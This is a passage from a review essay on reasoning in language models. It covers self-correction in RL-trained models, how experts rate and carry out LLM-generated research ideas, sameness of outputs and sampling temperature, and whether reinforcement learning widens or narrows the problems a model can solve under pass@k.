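| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 points |
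| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 points |

Shifts did not become more useful later in training. In the crosswords, traces with a shift were correct 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for traces without one, but the adjusted difference was too uncertain to establish a benefit.

Events that met the full definition were rarer still, at 1.79 percent of samples. In mathematics, a separate search found them in at most 0.6 percent of problem-checkpoint pairs, even with the most favourable thresholds. One such event occurred on the problem of minimising $\frac1a+\frac1b+\frac4c+\frac{16}d$ for positive variables that sum to 1. In one of its eight attempts, the smallest model first decided that the expression had no finite minimum, then switched to a standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means and gave the right answer, 64. The other seven attempts failed.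 The shift counts as a gain of 87.5 percentage points, but this figure comes from a single trace.

### Why a helpful shift can look harmful

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a means of self-correction. The low accuracy of shifted traces does not establish this, because models may change course mainly when they are already in trouble. Hard problems are one cause of trouble, and adjusting for the problem removes more than half of the gap in all three models. But attempts at the same problem also differ, and the adjustment cannot tell an attempt that has gone wrong from one that is going well.

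Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. Eighty go well from the start, never shift and succeed 75 percent of the time. The other twenty go wrong early. Ten of these continue without a shift and have a 5 percent chance of success, while the other ten shift to a new approach, which raises their chance to 20 percent. Attempts with a shift are then correct 20 percent of the time, and attempts without one are correct 67 percent of the time. Shifting therefore appears to lower accuracy by 47 points, even though it quadrupled the chance of success in the attempts where it occurred.

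A fair test would compare continuations from the same point in a reasoning trace, with and without the shift. Bogdan and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their resampling experiments and found that expressions of doubt were among the most influential sentences.

### Forcing the model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested what happens when someone else triggers the reconsideration. After a normal first attempt, they queried the model again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 8.41 points. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

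The paper's introduction attributes this gain to reconsidering under high entropy, but the figure covers all the mathematics traces. To measure uncertainty, the researchers averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over each first attempt. In a somewhat larger sample, the 20 percent of attempts with the highest entropy gained 15.4 points and the rest gained 5.8. Some of this difference would probably appear even without the added sentence. High-entropy attempts were correct only 20 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the others. Some of the high-entropy attempts were unlucky, so a fresh attempt at the same problem would tend to be more typical and do better.

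Entropy strongly predicted success in a smaller follow-up with three other cues. But in the larger sample, it had no clear relation to second-pass accuracy once a regression accounted for the problem and the first result, so the case for reconsidering specifically when entropy is high is weaker than the 15-point gain suggests.

The second pass also gives the model another chance to answer, with a new allowance of 750 tokens. All the cues in the study told the model to reconsider, so none of the tests separates the effect of that instruction from the effect of a second attempt. The method raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 6.0 points but lowered Llama's by 4.2, and it made almost no difference in crosswords or Rush Hour.

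Even so, the experiment has an important advantage over the comparison of spontaneous shifts because the researchers triggered reconsideration whether or not an attempt was going badly. In the Qwen models, reconsideration helped when the researchers triggered it but was associated with failure when the model started it. We would expect this if spontaneous shifts were useful but happened mostly in failing attempts. The result makes their low accuracy much weaker evidence against them, though it doesn't prove that they are useful.

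### What small models can reveal about stronger ones

The models in the main experiments were small, and training barely improved some of them. The smallest went from 31 to 35 percent on MATH-500, while R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 more than quadrupled. An aha moment has few chances to appear in a model that learns so little. Such a model may also flag an error without being able to produce a better solution.

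d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did test two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and again found lower accuracy in mathematics traces with a shift. In their tests, however, R1 solved only about 54 percent of MATH-500 problems without a shift, whereas DeepSeek reported 97.3 percent overall. The mathematics prompt limited output to 750 tokens, which may explain much of the difference, since R1 was trained to write long traces. The paper also gives inconsistent rates for R1's shifts, about 5 percent in its tables and at most 0.25 percent in its text. These results say little about how R1 reasons in normal use.

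The method can also miss changes of course, because it detects them only when the response contains a recognised cue. Relying on cues worked for the smallest Qwen model, since human annotators found no shifts in 100 responses that lacked cue words. But Kou and colleagues describe a model that, after training on reasoning traces, opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead of "wait". The judge's rules exclude both words unless something else shows a correction, so the judge could miss many of that model's shifts.

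### Following a hypothesis through a picture puzzle

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tracked what models were considering before and after each apparent aha moment as they worked on 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures, letters and their arrangement. Psychologists use such puzzles to study insight because solvers often have to abandon their first interpretation of a picture. In a pilot, ten models made 0.53 substantial revisions per rebus puzzle, compared with 0.32 per AIME problem and only 0.03 per MATH-500 problem, which makes MATH-500 a poor place to look for insight in strong models.

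The researchers divided each trace into steps and recorded the candidate answer, the evidence in use and how well the two fitted together. They scored each of these from 0 to 1 and took the average:

$$Q=\frac{q_{\text{answer}}+q_{\text{evidence}}+q_{\text{consistency}}}{3}$$

In one puzzle, the letters M and A appear inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash's first candidates were "man-in-the-moon" and "men in", which scored 0 for the answer and 0.5 each for evidence and consistency, an average of 0.33. It then wrote that it should sound the clue out carefully, read the picture as "M, A in E" and arrived at "Maine", which scored 1. Soon afterwards it wrote "Let us reconsider" but gave the same answer for the same reasons. Guo and colleagues counted only the switch to "Maine" as a substantial revision, because a revision has to change the answer, the evidence or the consistency between them.

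This method is more reliable than searching for reflective phrases. On 110 traces in which people had confirmed 62 effective revisions, it had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms, of 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for the phrase search. However, most of the labelling relied on AI models. When two of them labelled the same 50 traces, their agreement on individual events, also measured by F1, was 77 percent.

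### Good ideas that models abandon

The eleven models in the main test solved between 14 and 57 percent of the puzzles, and Qwen 3.8 Max solved the most. Together they made 6,386 substantial revisions. In 38 percent of these, the model improved its position and kept the improvement. In another 22 percent, it found something better and then dropped it. Only 5 percent left the model worse off, and the rest brought no improvement.

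Some models kept far more of the better positions they found than others did. GPT-5.5 kept 92 percent, while ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro kept 40 percent. Models also often failed to act on problems they noticed. In 33 to 67 percent of the traces where they identified a conflict between an answer and the evidence, depending on the model, they made no effective revision afterwards.

Guo and colleagues also compared each model's first favoured answer with its final answer, in traces that contained both. The final answers were more accurate for all eleven models, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points, although the gain was statistically clear for only four. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and abandoned 6 of 101 right ones. This comparison avoids much of the selection problem in the study of small models because it follows the same attempt over time. It gives a more favourable picture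 of revision, but it does not cover hidden reasoning. The researchers ran several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with their built-in reasoning switched off, and analysed only the reasoning in their visible answers.

Many failures had little to do with insight. When the researchers described the pictures in words, the accuracy of three models rose by 10 to 16 points. These models had often failed to see the clue properly, so they could not have reinterpreted it.

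Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier text makes it more likely to keep a wrong answer. They stopped two Qwen models just after a conflict with their wrong answer appeared in their reasoning. The models then continued with either their full reasoning or only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Removing the earlier reasoning reduced how often the models kept their wrong answer, from 57 to 25 percent for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 48 to 9 percent for Qwen 3.8 Max.

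Most of the new answers were wrong too. Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer in 11 of 60 cases without its earlier reasoning and 6 of 60 with it, a difference that could be chance. When their starting answer was right, both models made more mistakes without the earlier reasoning. The preceding text thus makes a model more likely to keep its current idea, whether good or bad, but removing that text does not supply a better one. When Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote three separate continuations without the earlier reasoning, at least one reached the right answer in 16 of the 60 cases, but the model picked the right answer from the three in only 10.

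## Research ideas sampled from language models

Anyone can check whether a model's new interpretation of a rebus is better than its old one by comparing both with the correct answer, but a research idea has no known correct answer, so experts have to judge it. An expert who calls an idea novel mostly means that he or she had not expected it. Two linked studies tested how well such judgments hold up by having experts rate generated ideas and then having researchers carry them out.

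### Blind ratings of proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. They matched these with 49 proposals on the same topics from a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that the writing would not reveal its source. 79 reviewers then rated the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

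The program's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. For feasibility, the averages were 6.34 and 6.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers often disagreed. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

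The comparison was also uneven. Most of the researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas, so it was not their best work. The program generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by the model. Its 49 proposals were the winners from about 1,400 distinct ideas. As the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes, the result compares two processes of generation and selection. It does not show that a typical sample from the model was more novel than a typical idea from a researcher.

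### Carrying the ideas out

For the second study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from the first. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. New blind reviews of the papers gave these average scores:

| Rating | Researchers' ideas, proposal | Researchers' ideas, paper | Program's ideas, proposal | Program's ideas, paper |
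|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The program's ideas fell significantly more in score than the researchers' ideas on all four ratings. Their scores ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance.

The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and some wrote that their score assumed it would. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the method had not changed and a failed experiment does not make it less new. Reviewers spent 53 minutes on each paper, compared with 32 on each proposal, so they may have noticed similarities to earlier work that the first reviewers missed. Disappointing results may also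 have lowered every score, since a paper's overall rating was closely correlated with all its other scores. In either case, a proposal's novelty score reflects more than the novelty of the idea.

Six of the program's ideas called for human evaluation, often by native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six did not change the conclusions. The study covers only prompting methods, which are cheap to test, and ideas in other fields may fare differently.

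### Ideas that were already in print

An idea can also surprise reviewers because they have not read the paper it repeats. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that generated research documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' program, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 if much of the method combined two or three earlier papers.

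Twelve documents, or 24 percent, received a score of 4 or 5 that the earlier papers' authors confirmed. Including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors raises the share to 36 percent. One of the four published examples was a proposal to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". This was the weighted adjacency matrix from a 2023 paper under a new name, and the proposal's other steps also matched that paper. The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

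Si and colleagues' program included a search for similar papers, which removed only about 1 percent of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested this kind of search on deliberate paraphrases of 480 papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it detected 51 percent of them, compared with 89 percent when the model was given the original paper, so the main difficulty was finding the source.

Experts told to expect copying may see too much of it, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four of the scores by at least two points. The experts examined no proposals written by people, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed the same test.

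### Ratings of newer systems

Proposals from more recent systems have been rated more highly. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) describes a program that reconstructs how several lines of research developed and looks for ideas that connect them. Five experts rated its ideas about as highly as real papers overall, but rated the papers higher on feasibility and expected effectiveness. The experts were again rating untested proposals, and ratings of this kind fell sharply in the 2025 study.

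Comparing newer models' proposals with published work is also a problem because the models may have trained on that work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from six models with papers from 2026. Four of the models came out that year and may have trained on some of the papers, so the study compares them with the two older models to see whether this exposure helps.

### Many samples, few ideas

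Sampling thousands of ideas is of little use if most are duplicates. Of the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues generated per topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the last.

Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar these were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

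These figures are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that some of this gap is expected, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all pairs exceeded 0.8. The sameness is therefore real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

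The objection also casts doubt on the count of 200 research ideas, because Si and colleagues discarded any idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. They chose this threshold after inspecting examples, and they used a different embedding model, so the error rate may have been much lower. But even rare errors add up when each idea has to pass a comparison with all the others. If 1 percent of pairs of different ideas exceeded the threshold, independently of one another, a new idea would survive comparison with 200 earlier ones with a probability of only

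$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

The supply of new ideas would then seem to run dry sooner than it really did.

Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80 percent of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the entropy of the choice was about 0.9 bits, less than a fair coin toss. People's answers might not be much more varied, since the comparison goes back to Heraclitus. Neither team has a usable set of human answers to test this.

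### What higher temperatures do

The obvious remedy is to make sampling more random by raising the temperature. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024). They gave Llama 2-Chat, a model from 2023, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. Each increase of 1 in temperature raised novelty by 0.31 points and lowered coherence by 0.24 points. Over the whole range, novelty rose by about 0.6 points and coherence fell by about 0.5.

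Novelty here meant only that a story differed from the one the model wrote at a temperature near zero. The embeddings suggested that higher temperatures produced unusual stories sooner, but not kinds of story that lower temperatures could never produce. The experiment used one prompt and one model, and the software sampled from only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which prevented the worst effects of high temperature on the text.

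Jiang and colleagues sampled many newer models at a temperature of 2, using min-p, which drops tokens far less probable than the most probable one. In this test, 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Temperature has so little effect because many models assign almost all the probability to one answer. In early 2026, Smith reported in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!* that Claude Opus 4.5, asked 100 times for a random male name at the default temperature, answered "Marcus" every time. If the name's probability were below 97 percent, 100 identical answers would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so its surprisal was probably under 0.05 bits.

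Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, worked out how much heat it would take to overcome such certainty. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the model's favourite answer was more than a million times as probable as the runner-up, a difference of 14 in natural logarithms. Temperature divides this difference, so a 70 to 30 split requires

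$$\frac{14}{T}=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85,\qquad T\approx 17$$

The highest setting OpenAI allows is 2. At 17, the model would mostly produce nonsense. Suppose 50,000 other tokens each start 30 below the favourite on the same logarithmic scale, so they almost never appear. At 17, each would be about a sixth as likely as A, and the combined probability of A and B would fall to about 1 in 5,700.

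### Training towards the typical answer

The certainty comes largely from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five tasks like the one with A and B. They measured the share of probability each model put in the wrong place, which is 0 for perfect sampling. It was about 0.2 for all three base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned versions. Further training a base model on a huge amount of code and text did not increase this share. Writing one token at a time cannot be the main cause of the sameness, since base models write that way too.

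Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the people whose ratings guide much of this training, because people tend to prefer familiar text. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability the base model gives to an answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's true quality, they show that training on such ratings leads to

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

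where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and $\beta$ is how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature of whole answers to $1/\gamma$. For example, suppose the base model gives two equally good ideas probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. With $\gamma=2$, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the less common idea drops to 6 percent.

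Zhang and colleagues found that, in 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. Some of this preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity. The preference also cannot fully explain why error rises after tuning. A tuned Mistral model in Jang and colleagues' comparison had learned from example answers rather than ratings, and its error still rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

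Example answers alone can narrow a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Asking for several answers at once

If post-training has made a model's individual answers too predictable, a user can ask for several at once. Zhang and colleagues use a method they call verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a set of answers and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They reason that the most typical response to this request is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

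The stated probabilities may not be the reason verbalized sampling helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply asking for many answers at once. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87 percent with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 percent. Both methods probably work because a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate requests.

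Other changes to the prompt also help. Smith got far more varied names by putting a few random words before the request, much like the random letters in the graph experiments. Telling a model to be original is less reliable. When Smith asked for a name from any culture in history, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers became less varied, and nearly half of its female names were "Amara". Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unexpected metaphors made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

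More varied ideas are useful only if someone can recognise the good ones. In the 2024 study, one of the researchers also picked 49 of the program's ideas by hand. The model's tournament had chosen only 17 of these. Reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the tournament's winners. The model had generated ideas that the reviewers would have rated higher, but its own ranking had not selected them.

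## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

If a program can check answers, a user can sample thousands of attempts and keep one that passes, so even a very improbable solution becomes useful. Reinforcement learning makes models succeed much more often on the first attempt. It may do this by adding solutions that the model could not produce before, or by making rare solutions common.

### How many attempts a rare solution takes

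If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Take a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. A hundred attempts will find it about 1 percent of the time. For an even chance, a user needs

$$k=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-0.0001)}\approx 6{,}900$$

attempts, and the average wait for the first success is 10,000. Each extra bit of surprisal doubles these numbers. An idea at 20 bits, which takes about a million attempts on average, needs about 727,000 for an even chance.

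Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample of $n$ attempts, of which $c$ were correct. Putting $c/n$ into the formula in place of $p$ gives a result that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains how to avoid this bias with the estimator

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct and $k=2$, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate is 0.5. The simpler method gives 0.44. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

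With $n$ attempts at a problem, no estimator can reveal much about success rates far below $1/n$. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compares a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts with one it solves once in 100,000. In 256 attempts, the model will usually solve neither. In 4,096 attempts, it would have a 98 percent chance of solving the first at least once and a 4 percent chance of solving the second.

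### Coverage is useful only with a verifier

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem from language models and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. With more attempts, Gemma-2B's coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02 to 7.1 percent. On competition mathematics, the coverage of a model with 160 million parameters rose from 0.27 to 57 percent. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software issues in one attempt and 56 percent in 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 percent.

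Coverage often grew by a similar amount each time the number of attempts increased tenfold. This makes sense if success probabilities vary across problems by many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase then makes another group of problems likely to be solved. With this pattern, steady gains require exponentially more attempts, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes as typical of brute force.

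These gains are of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on mathematics problems rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer by majority vote, by the score of a second model trained to judge answers, and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. A majority vote will never choose a correct answer that appears in one attempt out of a hundred if the same mistake appears in thirty. Automatic verifiers also make errors. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

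Google DeepMind's systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use the verifier during the search. A language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the system puts some of the best into the prompt for the next round. Later attempts can therefore build on earlier ones, which can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that a result needs two improvements, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any attempt. Independent attempts would take a million tries on average to produce both at once. The system can select for the first improvement and then search for the second only if the first raises the score by itself. In that case, finding both takes about 2,000 attempts on average.

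### The case that training narrows what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier even earlier, to change the model's probabilities. If this creates new solutions, the trained model should still solve more problems than its base model however many attempts both get. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their main base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions used GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, on two sets of mathematics problems. They tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also used programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures to compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

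The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

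A model can get better at solving problems in one attempt but worse at solving them in many if training affects problems unevenly. For example, training might raise the success rate on one problem from 10 to 80 percent but lower it on another from 2 to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 would then rise from 6 to 40 percent, while average pass@256 would fall from nearly 100 to 51 percent.

Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back others for testing:

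| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning traces, widened that range. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

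Lucky guesses by the base model do not explain the whole result. They are a concern because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts at the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one attempt with correct reasoning on five of six such problems, and the trained model on four of six. On a set of grade-school problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. These hand checks cover few problems, but the curves also crossed in programming, where an attempt is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

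The paper's strongest claim, that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths, has less support. Yue and colleagues took 16 of the trained model's traces for each of two AIME problems and calculated their average surprisal per token under the base model. This average was low, like that of the base model's own more probable traces. But an average over a long trace is a poor test for a few very improbable tokens, because a single token with a surprisal of 20 bits adds only 0.02 bits to the average over 1,000 tokens.

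Their results also include exceptions to the narrowing. They compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts. The model trained with Reinforce++ did slightly better than the base model on all three problem sets.

### Which crossings hold up

Yang re-examined the crossings with a statistical test that requires clear evidence of both an early gain and a later loss. Of nine publicly available trained models, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for multiple tests. The curves of the four models that Yue and colleagues had also used all crossed, between 25 and 74 attempts, but for three of them the later loss could have been due to chance. With 1,000 problems, the test often had too little power to detect a small loss, so these results don't settle whether the crossings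 are real.

Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31 percent of its attempts and its trained version in 12 percent, and every unfinished attempt counted as a failure. Yang therefore raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems that were not in the first model's training data. Their starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model.

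| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The losses of the two smaller models passed the strict test. Neither larger model showed a clear loss, so the crossing is not a general law.

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they trained for too short a time. The table's entry for ProRL, a 2025 method for much longer training, bears on this reply. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model comes to dominate. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that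 simply extending a run made programming scores drop sharply, and that such resets restored progress. ProRL's developers argue that long training on varied tasks extends what a model can solve. In Yang's test, their model had the largest gain with one attempt but still fell behind with 128. That test covered only mathematics, and on programming problems Yang found no clear loss.

The losses came from a few problems on which training made the model much worse. ProRL never solved 33 of the 1,060 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and the crossing disappears when those 33 are excluded. Difficulty alone does not explain which problems were lost. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

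On the lost problems, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the attempts, apparently because reinforcement learning had made a tempting mistake more likely. For nine such problems from an earlier test, Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and only 17 percent of its continuations reached the right answer.

Yang also trained several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. The base model overtook four versions trained with GRPO after about 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems ahead of them. These differences are small, and only one of the four crossings passed the strict test. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished with 24 more problems solved. This supports the earlier finding from distillation that text from outside the model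 can widen its coverage.

Other studies from 2026 report both gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that GRPO lost 6.3 percent of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4 percent that it could not. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but its coverage grew rather than narrowed.

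*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, once a model has specialised strategies for different problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Overall coverage can still be higher, as it was for AceReason, because a model can become somewhat less likely to solve a problem on each attempt and still solve it within 128 attempts.

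### Better answers without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training or verifier. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw a whole text $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=4$$

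A low temperature applies the same power to each next-token distribution separately, which favours different texts. Suppose there are three possible answers, each two tokens long. One begins with A and has a probability of 0.4. The other two begin with B and have a probability of 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the first token is B 84 percent of the time, because the answers that begin with B have a combined probability of 0.6. Power sampling with a power of 4 chooses A 61 percent of the time, because the most probable complete answer begins with A.

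Nobody can compute $p(x)^4$ for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours texts with a higher probability under the base model. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block. The whole process uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

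On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling, 74.8 percent with power sampling and 78.5 percent after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0 percent, so most of the gain from power sampling did not depend on the new method. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, power sampling scored 57.3 percent and GRPO 53.7 percent. With many attempts per problem, power sampling solved as many MATH-500 problems as the base model, while GRPO solved fewer.

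*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for ordinary sampling and 23.1 percent after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, it did better than ordinary sampling, but no better than always choosing the most probable token. Part of the problem was that power sampling nearly doubled the share of AIME responses with no final answer. Still, the results suggest that sharpening the base model's distribution explains much less of the gain from reinforcement learning on problems where good solutions are rare.

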